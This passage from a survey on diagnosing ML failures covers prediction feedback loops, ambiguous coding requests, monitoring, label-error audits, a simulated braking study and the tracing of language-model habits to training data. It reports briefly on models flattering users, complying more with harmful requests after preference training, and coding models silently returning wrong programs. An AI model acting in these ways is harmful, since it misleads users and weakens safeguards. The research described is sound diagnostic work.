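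Predictions can also prevent the outcomes they forecast. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would return to hospital without extra care and 10% would return with it, and doctors provide it whenever the predicted risk exceeds 25%. The first model predicts 40%, the patients get the extra care, and 10% return. A model retrained on those records predicts 10%, so doctors stop the extra care and 40% return. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining can settle into this kind of oscillation. The predicted risk can also converge, but to a score that reflects the effect of its own use. They show that a better method of fitting the model may appear to perform worse, so a hospital might reject it.

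Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The doctors' 25% cut-off breaks the second condition, because a small change in the score can determine whether a patient gets care.

The loan and hospital examples call for different remedies. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts a readmission model, whose warnings are meant to help prevent the readmissions it predicts, with a model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient whom the second model expects to die, the death will appear to confirm the prediction. Leaving some patients unscored would show what happens without a model, but it may deny them useful care.

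### Requests that leave the task open

A general-purpose language model receives part of its specification only when a user types a request. If the request is incomplete, the model might interpret it differently on different attempts, much as copies trained from different seeds can disagree on unfamiliar cases. Several tools rely on this by sampling multiple programs for the same request and asking the user a question if the programs behave differently.

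Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested that assumption on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. They used 378 tasks, with each description rewritten in three ways: one made it ambiguous, one left out requirements, and one added contradictions. Each of three models wrote ten programs for each description, with the usual randomness in its output. Programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the benchmark's test inputs. The table shows how often all ten were the same.

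| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 56.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 50.3% | 57.4% |

The range from 50.3% to 73.0% therefore covers nine combinations of model and fault, and is not a margin of error. These percentages are not failure rates either, because the ten matching programs were sometimes correct. The programs matched but were wrong in 23 to 55% of the rewritten tasks, compared with roughly 10% of the originals.

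One of the original tasks already had this fault. The task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. The model's reading seems at least as natural as the intended one. In this study, a "wrong" answer is one that differs from what the task's author wanted. Nobody could reliably guess a requirement that the description omits, but the more serious problem is that the user gets no warning.

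Taking more samples helps, but unevenly. With 25 programs per task, the range fell to 23.8–61.6%, and the figure for Qwen3-32B on ambiguous tasks dropped from 73.0% to 23.8%. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, if ten programs match, a different one could still appear in up to 26% of further attempts, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 1% takes 300 samples per task.

In simulated conversations, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and another language model with access to the intended program answered. The success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23.0% of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, its questions concerned differences between its programs, so they could miss a more basic mistake that all the programs shared.

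Examples in a request seem to help. In HumanEval, another set of Python problems, the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, and the same procedure came within 1.2 points of the original success rate. The researchers deliberately introduced most of these faults into short, self-contained tasks, and the models are weaker than today's best. The rates may therefore differ for current models and for programmers' real requests.

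### What monitoring can catch

After release, developers can keep checking a system's inputs, outputs and results. This works best for faults that appear as a change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that looks for harmful shifts before anyone knows the correct answers, although its guarantees depend on certain assumptions. But an alarm for changes would miss a model that was poor from the start, such as the original sepsis model if it performed equally badly every month.

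Finding a fault that was present at launch requires correct answers and an absolute standard. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, notes that correct answers often arrive late or for only some cases, and that overall scores can hide failures in small groups. A monitor can detect those failures if it reports results for each group separately and has enough cases from each. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) recommends repeated local validation, which would have revealed the alert burden at Michigan and the need for different thresholds elsewhere. Local validation would not correct a bad definition of sepsis if the hospital used the same definition to check the model.

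Feedback can make monitoring understate or overstate a model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues show that when doctors treat the patients a readmission model flags, fewer of those patients return, so its warnings look less accurate than they are. A monitor could then raise a false alarm. The model's low-risk predictions may look more accurate than they are, so the monitor could also miss a real decline. Restricting the check to untreated patients avoids the problem only under certain conditions, according to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). Otherwise, analysts must adjust for each patient's chance of treatment, using weights like those for unrepresentative samples, or assign treatment at random. In the loan example, predictions and outcomes eventually match exactly, so comparing them would never reveal that the model had raised the default rate. The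 bank would need a comparison group whose interest rates did not depend on the model.

Usage logs can reveal some off-label use, such as a hospital model running during outpatient visits, but not how much a judge relied on a risk score when choosing a sentence. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that poor performance for particular groups and poor integration into hospital work fall outside regular reporting, even when a hospital notices them.

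For coding models, a monitor that measures agreement between samples will catch some unclear requests but miss those where every sample makes the same wrong assumption. Tests that the model writes from the same request may not help, since they can contain the same assumption. Someone who knows what the program is for has to supply an example or check the result.

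## How can developers find the stage at which a predictive system went wrong?

Monitoring can show that a system is failing without showing why. For example, the Epic sepsis model did worse at Michigan than in its maker's tests. That gap alone could have meant that Michigan's patients were different or that the two teams defined sepsis differently, and each problem would need a different fix.

Developers can separate such explanations by changing one stage of the pipeline, holding the others fixed and checking whether the fault changes. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the care-management tool's label, from cost to illness, and nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. The hiring engineer unintentionally ran the same kind of test when he changed the sample. The model behaved as before, which was evidence that the fault lay elsewhere.

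Retraining a model to check every suspected cause takes a lot of time and computing power. Developers can often use less of both by first testing the finished model with different cases and labels, leaving the model itself unchanged.

### Splitting the error into parts

As before, let P be the distribution that the examples came from and Q the use population, and let Y′ be the recorded labels and Y the intended ones. Write e(P, Y′) for the model's error on cases from P, judged against the recorded labels. This is the ordinary held-out error. Then

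e(Q, Y) = e(P, Y′) + [e(Q, Y′) − e(P, Y′)] + [e(Q, Y) − e(Q, Y′)]

A model's error in use, measured against the intended labels, equals its held-out error, plus the change in error when test cases are drawn from the population where the model is used, plus the further change when those cases are relabelled to the intended standard. The equation holds for any model because the intermediate terms cancel. Either change can be negative.

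Suppose that a forum trains a filter to detect offensive comments, using labels from crowd workers who saw each comment on its own. The filter disagrees with those labels on 5% of the held-out test. The forum then draws a fresh sample of current comments and has crowd workers label it in the same way, and the error is 9%. Finally, experienced moderators read each thread and relabel the fresh sample. Against their labels, the error is 17%:

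5% + 4% + 8% = 17%

Labelling looks like twice as big a problem as sampling. But suppose the moderators had begun by relabelling the original test set, and the error there had come to 11%. Relabelling would then account for 6 points, and moving to current comments for another 6:

5% + 6% + 6% = 17%

The table shows how both splits can be right. In this invented case, replies make up 20% of the old sample and 60% of current comments, and the filter does worse on replies.

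| Labels used as the standard | Error on opening comments | Error on replies | Error on old sample | Error on current comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' | 3% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| Moderators' | 8% | 23% | 11% | 17% |

Relabelling adds 5 points to the error on opening comments and 10 to the error on replies, so it raises the overall error more in a sample with more replies. Two of the 17 points arise only because the forum has both problems, and they are counted as part of the effect of whichever change comes second.

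*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order. Here it would assign 5 points to re-sampling and 7 to relabelling. The average treats the two changes evenly, but it doesn't correspond to any step the forum could take. With only two changes, reporting the measured error for all four combinations is more informative, but this soon becomes impractical because ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

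The method also requires knowing which variables cause which. If an illness becomes more common, its symptoms will too, and an analyst who assumed that the symptoms changed first would misidentify the cause. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same loss of performance is attributed entirely to the features under one causal account and entirely to the outcome under another. They point out that observational data are generally not enough to determine which account is right.

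Developers can't tell from any of these splits how much a repair would achieve. For example, retraining the filter on the moderators' labels might remove much less than 8 points if the filter receives only single comments and the moderators' judgements depend on the thread.

### Testing on fresh cases

To measure the re-sampling term, developers need new cases from the use population, labelled by the old procedure. They also need enough cases to detect a change. With 500 new comments, an error rate of 9% has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, so a 4-point change would be only just distinguishable from chance.

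Keeping the labelling procedure fixed is also hard, as Recht and colleagues' attempt to copy ImageNet's test set showed. The models still ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new images, so a team that only wanted the best model would have chosen the same one.

A model may do worse on new cases because difficult kinds of case have become more common, or because similar cases now have different answers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate these two causes in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They train a classifier to predict whether a case came from the old sample or the new one. Cases it cannot confidently assign to either sample are of a kind found in both, so the method gives them more weight and compares the model's errors on them between the two samples. Any remaining difference reflects a change in the answers. The rest of the lost performance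 comes from a change in the mix of cases, including cases that the old sample hardly contained.

They demonstrated the method with US census data, training models to predict whether a person had a job. They introduced each fault themselves, so that they knew the right diagnosis:

- They trained a model in West Virginia without data on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to different answers for similar people. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
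- They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the loss mainly to people unlike those in the training data. A model trained on more people of all ages was 73% accurate.
- They trained a model on people of all ages but with too many under 26, and it was 69% accurate. The method found that more of the loss came from kinds of people who were already in the sample. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy to 80%.

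The diagnosis helped to choose the repair each time, but in the first case an analyst would still have had to identify education as the missing feature. Different labelling in the two states, or a real difference between their job markets, could have produced the same result.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test subgroups for changes in the mix of cases and in how features relate to the outcome, then look for the features responsible. In one study, they moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but it fell by 15.4% in a subgroup comprising 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. The tests for both kinds of change pointed to the number of emergency visits, which suggested that the feature's meaning may have changed.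 When the researchers checked, they found that the two hospitals' data had counted visits differently.

The fault was in r, the function that records features, so a developer who looked only at sampling and labels would have missed it. When Singh and colleagues corrected the counts, the change in patient mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

### Checking the labels

To measure the relabelling term, developers need people who can apply the intended standard to a random sample of cases. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to use software to pick out the labels that look wrong.

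Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict labels for the rest, so that no prediction was for an example the model had been trained on. They used the predictions to estimate how often examples of each class were mislabelled as each of the others, and from that the total number of errors. They then flagged that many examples, starting with those where the predictions most strongly favoured a different label. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in two very large collections, where workers reviewed a sample. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with its label.

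On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, which implied that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, the method flagged 5,440 and workers confirmed 2,916, or about 6% of the set.

A separate review by experts found errors in 41% of a sample of flagged ImageNet images, but also in 16% of unflagged ones. Since the method had left 89% of the images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20% than 6%. Most of the missed errors were images that fitted more than one label. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have errors, so the flags are useful for choosing what to check when reviewers can check only a few images, but they are a poor measure of the error rate.

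Searches for disagreements between a model and its annotators' labels are especially poor at finding mistakes that annotators share, because a model trained on those labels tends to make the same mistakes. In the forum's case, the 8-point rise must come from comments on which the filter and the crowd agreed with each other but not with the moderators. A search for disagreements between the filter and the crowd would find none of these comments, whereas a random sample would include them in proportion to how common they are.

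Correcting the labels can also make less difference than one would expect from the number of errors. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the errors they had found, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed. Among the mislabelled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed when the corrected labels replaced the originals: the best model fell to 29th, and the worst, ResNet-18, rose to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the annotators' mistakes more thoroughly. But they had used a ResNet-50 to find the errors and propose the corrections, which probably favoured that model and similar ones, such as the smaller ResNet-18.

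### Looking inside the held-out error

Fresh cases and new labels cannot explain the forum's original 5%. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a model's error into noise, bias and variance, and compares each between groups. Noise is the error even the best possible predictor would make, because the features do not determine the answer. Bias is the additional error the training procedure typically makes, for example because its family of functions is too simple. Variance is the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the sample.

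More examples reduce variance, while reducing noise takes more informative features, and reducing bias usually takes a more flexible model. A *learning curve*, which plots error against the number of training examples, n, can help to show which repair is needed. Chen and colleagues fit a curve for each group of the form

e(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

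A model might err on 30% of cases from a small group, then on 20% after its developers collect four times as many examples from that group. If β is ½, each fourfold increase halves the first term, so that term must have fallen from 20 points to 10, and δ is 10%. Another fourfold increase would bring the error to 15%, but no number of examples would bring it below 10%. If the error for everyone else levels off at 4%, closing the last 6 points of the gap would require new features or a different kind of model.

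Chen and colleagues looked for the source of errors in a model that used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, so part of it came from too little data. But among executives and managers, a model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available features predicted the men's pay better than the women's, and that finer job categories might help.

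A learning curve cannot reveal a faulty label, since a filter trained on more crowd labels will only get closer to the crowd's judgement. Extrapolating from a curve is also risky. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured curves for many learning methods on 265 datasets and found that about 14% were significantly ill-behaved. In some, error rose as the sample grew, and in others it fell suddenly after a long plateau. The share was 3% for random forests, the method used for the census curves, but 28% for a simple neural network.

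Developers can vary the number of training examples and plot a learning curve. They can also keep the data fixed and retrain the model with new random seeds. A fault that appears in only some of the retrained models suggests underspecification, while one that appears in all of them suggests a problem with the data, the target or the objective.

### Finding the cases that fail

An average error also doesn't show which cases are failing. Developers can search for failing groups automatically, often by clustering failed cases that the model represents similarly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of these tools find groups without explaining them, while others use a separate model to describe what the cases have in common. That description may explain little about why the original model failed.

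One method uses models that predict recognisable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those concepts. It changes one predicted concept at a time, measures how much the diagnosis changes, and then groups the mistakes by the concepts involved. The explanation comes from the model itself, but the method only works with models built this way. Evidence about such tools is also narrow because, according to *GH-ESD* (2025), existing benchmarks mainly cover the classification of whole images and simplified misleading cues.

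A search over many groups is likely to find some that look bad by chance. If a team tests 40 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level, and all are equally well served, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by splitting the test cases in two. In the first half, they shuffle which cases have a given property to see how large a difference in error can arise by chance. They report a group only if its difference in the first half stands out from the shuffled ones and the second half shows a difference of at least ten points in the same direction.

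One test of the procedure used 160 questions that required the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in linked tables. The procedure correctly detected that the model made more errors when the path from a project to its code was longer: it got 65% wrong with three look-ups and 7.5% wrong with one. The procedure found no pattern in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. However, in simulations of this size, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for it to succeed 80% of the time. Finding no bad group in a small audit is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. A standard correction for testing many groups also produced fewer false reports than the new procedure.

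If developers already know which behaviour they require, they can check it directly with a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Kind of stress test | What developers do | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Divide an ordinary test set by some feature and compare the scores | Comparing face analysis across skin types | Groups that nobody recorded; errors in the labels |
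| Shifted | Test on cases that differ from the training data in a chosen way | Pixelating photographs | Which difference caused a drop, if several changed together |
| Contrastive | Alter a detail of one case and compare the model's answers | Replacing "you" with "they" in a harmless comment | Details that nobody thought to alter |

A contrastive test often needs no labels. If changing a detail of the input should not matter, the model's answers before and after the change should match, whatever the right answer is. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass. Someone also has to check that the change doesn't alter the right answer.

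### Automated braking

Bennaceur and colleagues combine several of these ideas in REAL, their framework for revising the requirements of learned systems. In REAL, a failure counts as a counterexample to the relation D, S ⊨ R. Engineers then decide whether to change the system, state its operating conditions more precisely or revise the requirement.

The engineers demonstrated REAL on a simulated car that had to avoid pedestrians. A learned detector, YOLOv5s, looked for people in the camera image, and a hand-written controller applied the brakes. The engineers wrote a grammar that defined a scenario as an actor, an environment and a behaviour. A search program generated scenarios from this grammar, ran them in the driving simulator CARLA and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. The search could find only failures in scenarios that the grammar could express,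 so testing a pedestrian who falls over, for example, would have required adding falling to the grammar.

The engineers then separated valid failures, which happen under conditions the system is supposed to handle, from spurious ones, which happen outside those conditions and show that the conditions need to be stated more clearly. Bennaceur and colleagues placed extreme fog outside the intended conditions but counted failures in 50% fog as valid. Classifying failures this way takes judgement, and a team could dismiss an awkward failure by declaring its conditions out of scope.

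The researchers varied one or two factors at a time to find the causes. When they kept the weather and the contrast of clothing fixed, the system consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. In other experiments they varied the distance and direction of crossing, the clothing, and the fog. They sorted the failures by hand into three groups: pedestrians who were too small, pedestrians who did not stand out from the background, and poor visibility. They then tried repairs at different layers of the system.

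| Layer | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use a larger detector, YOLOv5m | Detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds; late braking continued at short distances |
| Data | Fine-tune on 1,000 added examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in nominal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
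| Data | Fine-tune on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; failures with children and fog remained |
| System | Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs |
| Requirements | State limits on visibility, response time and confidence | The conditions and guarantees became explicit |

The two data repairs show that a failed repair does not rule out a fault in the stage it was applied to. A team that tried only the 50 examples might have concluded that the training data were not the problem. A successful repair also does not prove that its stage was at fault, since cautious braking prevented most of the collisions without making the detector any better at recognising children.

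Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the remaining late braking to the larger detector's slower response. This seems doubtful, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless delays built up over many images, something else was probably responsible. Testing the larger detector with its response time artificially matched to the smaller one's would help settle the question.

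The cautious braking result is also uncertain, because two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 26%. The researchers do not report how often the car braked unnecessarily, although smooth braking was one of their goals and an earlier change of thresholds had increased unnecessary braking. The fog experiment that first exposed the problem had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. No drivers, pedestrians or practising engineers helped decide which failures were acceptable, and the researchers did not compare their way of working with another.

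Even the most successful repair changed two things. The original detector had learned from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, whereas the 1,000 added examples came from a dataset made with the CARLA simulator. The detector may have improved because it was trained on more images of children, or because it adapted to the simulator's graphics. The second explanation is plausible, since the original detector had also been unreliable with adults in the first set of runs. Fine-tuning another copy of the original detector on 1,000 simulated adults and testing it on children would help to distinguish between these explanations.

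## How can an unwanted behaviour of a language model be traced back through its training?

A team can retrain a small pedestrian detector to test each suspected cause of a fault, but retraining a leading language model is usually too expensive for that. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, working mainly from outputs and training records.

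In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

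Mentions of creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as responses in other styles.

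A playful prompt could explain part of this, but the habit had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, compared with about half expected if the creatures had no effect on the score.

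OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To use invented numbers, if the share of Nerdy answers with goblins rose from 1% to 2%, the share of other answers with goblins might rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

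Reusing the model's answers could then strengthen the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers a model wrote earlier, and some of those answers mentioned goblins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant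 to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the words only in Codex and doesn't change the model.

There is direct evidence that the reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence that it caused their spread. Mentions would also have risen in parallel if some other part of training had made creature words more likely everywhere. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could grow without anyone using the Nerdy prompt, but not whether the reward or the recycled answers sustained it. Training the same model with and without the reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also gives no goblin counts for a model trained after the fixes.

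### Comparing saved copies of a model

Developers can narrow the search by testing *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the training between them produced it. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for this because the institute publishes checkpoints from each stage along with the training data.

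Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used OLMo to trace a preference for harmless tasks that appears in the model's predictions of what a user will type. Developers want a chatbot to have this preference when it answers, but they have no reason to want it in these predictions. Its appearance there is unexpected because post-training normally adjusts a model only on the chatbot's own words.

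Anthropic researchers devised the test, which uses an unfinished message from a user. The user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, says that a coin flip will decide which to request, and stops after "it came up". The model has to predict the next word. Its probabilities for "heads" and "tails" are scaled to sum to 1, and the bias on that item is the probability of the outcome that stands for the harmless task minus the probability of the other. A model that treats the coin as fair has an average bias of zero.

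Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote every pair in four versions, varying which task came first and which was assigned to heads. Across the resulting 400 items, a bias towards one side of the coin or towards the first task averages out. For example, a model that always gave "heads" 60% would score +0.2 on half the items and −0.2 on the other half.

For OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about +0.10 before post-training, so the model gave the harmless outcome a 55% chance. The bias barely changed during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It then rose to about +0.40, or a 70% chance, during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A final stage of reinforcement learning left the bias unchanged in this version of the test.

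This result alone could not show whether the DPO algorithm or the preference data was responsible. OLMo 3 32B Think, a sister model built for reasoning, went through the same kinds of stages, including DPO, but its bias stayed near the starting value throughout, so DPO alone is not enough to produce the bias. The Instruct model's preference data ranked chat answers and so trained it in how to behave as an assistant, while the Think model's data contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's.

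The comparison suggests that the data caused the bias but doesn't isolate their effect, because the models also differ in version and in their other training. A cleaner test would be to train the Think model on the Instruct preference data and see whether the bias appears.

A model's internal bias can also change while its output score stays almost flat. Nguyen estimated the bias at each layer and found that, before post-training, it reached +0.31 in the later layers, but the final layers mostly cancelled it. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this internal bias while barely affecting the output. DPO then introduced a stronger bias that persisted through the final layers.

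A developer who measures only one behaviour can also misjudge how a training stage affected safety. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tested the smaller OLMo 3 7B Instruct on 43,960 questions that each forced a choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to trauma. The model's preference for safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that DPO made models, including a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 model, comply more often with harmful requests. DPO on chat data therefore seems to have strengthened the expectation that users will choose harmless tasks while weakening refusals of harmful ones.

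### Auditing preference data before training

Comparing checkpoints finds a problem after the developer has paid for the training run. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, by Bhalla and colleagues, proposes auditing the data before the run to identify what the model would learn from it.

They start with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as a refusal or a religious text. They run it over the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and group features that tend to occur together. For each group of features, they calculate how much more it appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and call this signed difference u. They then compare the average of u within one kind of data, K, with its average elsewhere:

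Δ = E[u | pair in K] − E[u | pair not in K]

Subtracting the second average corrects for differences that appear on every topic. Preferred answers may be longer, for example, and so show more of many features whatever the question. Suppose features associated with praise are stronger in the preferred answer by 0.20 in physics questions and by 0.05 in other questions. The difference, Δ = 0.15, suggests that the data reward flattery more in physics than elsewhere. A developer can then read the answer pairs that produce this difference and decide whether the pattern is intended.

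Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to stop a model learning an unwanted trait:

- **Filtering** removes examples, or individual words, that show the trait.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward, like the penalty for long answers described earlier.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which developers remove after training.
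- **Activation steering** pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it.

All four methods aim to reduce how much the trait contributes to the update, although the last two seem counterintuitive. In the exponential formula for preference training, the part of the reward that comes from the trait no longer changes the model.

To check these repairs, the researchers planted five traits in the training of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait only in the preferred answer. One trait, "Goblin Weave", was a habit of bringing up goblins. After training, goblins appeared in about half of the model's answers to one set of test prompts. The repairs generally reduced all five traits substantially, although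 removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, the experiment did not test whether the audit could discover a trait.

Researchers used preference pairs from Dolci, the public post-training data for OLMo 3, to predict which features would become more or less common. They then trained a model and measured the changes. Predictions based on features across the whole dataset had an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90% of the variation in the changes. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, had an R² of 0.58.

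The audit found examples in Dolci that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. Training four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters confirmed this effect, as they refused harmful requests less often after DPO than before. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is desirable. Reward shaping most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without adding many refusals of harmless ones. The audit also found flattering answers to speculative physics, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and invented links to sources of help.

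These narrower behaviours were harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. DPO still increased the fan fiction after they filtered out examples of it, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a larger collection of similar stories. The model was already very sycophantic before DPO, and even a heavy penalty during DPO only brought sycophancy back to about that level. Auditing one stage's data cannot reveal what the model learned in an earlier stage, so it works best together with checkpoint comparison.

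Removing one trait can also affect related ones. When the researchers targeted a single kind of formatting, such as bold text, the use of tables and emojis often changed too.

### Estimating the influence of individual examples

*Training-data attribution* starts from a behaviour and looks for the training examples that produced it. Ideally, a developer would remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, then repeat this for every example. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and an answer z′ that someone wants to explain, the usual estimate is

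I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. If both gradients point the same way, training on z also made z′ more likely. The matrix H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters.

A model with two parameters shows why H matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). The dot product with the answer's gradient gives both examples a score of 2. But if the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.5 and 2. Removing the first example would have less effect because the other data constrain the first parameter more tightly.

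*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may fail for language models. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but it rarely has. H is too large to calculate and invert, so researchers approximate it. Even the exact effect of removing one example can depend on randomness in retraining, and it may not reflect the combined effect of a group of examples.

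Researchers tested the influence estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the pattern or fact. Up to 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. A keyword search did better than every influence method on reflexives.

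Tracing is also harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. EK-FAC, a more elaborate approximation, fell from 70% to 45%.

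Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the way the methods score a document. Only a few words state the fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, then

∇L = (1 − p) × ∇L_odds

where L_odds is the negative logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other. Using L_odds and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The invented facts had distinctive names, however, so keyword search also performed well.

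The behaviour being traced can also be poorly defined. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (2026) found that the usual approach, which starts from the loss on test answers, tends to select training examples that share generic features with the question. Starting from a concept inside the model recovered the intended trait more directly.

### Does removing the suspected examples remove the behaviour?

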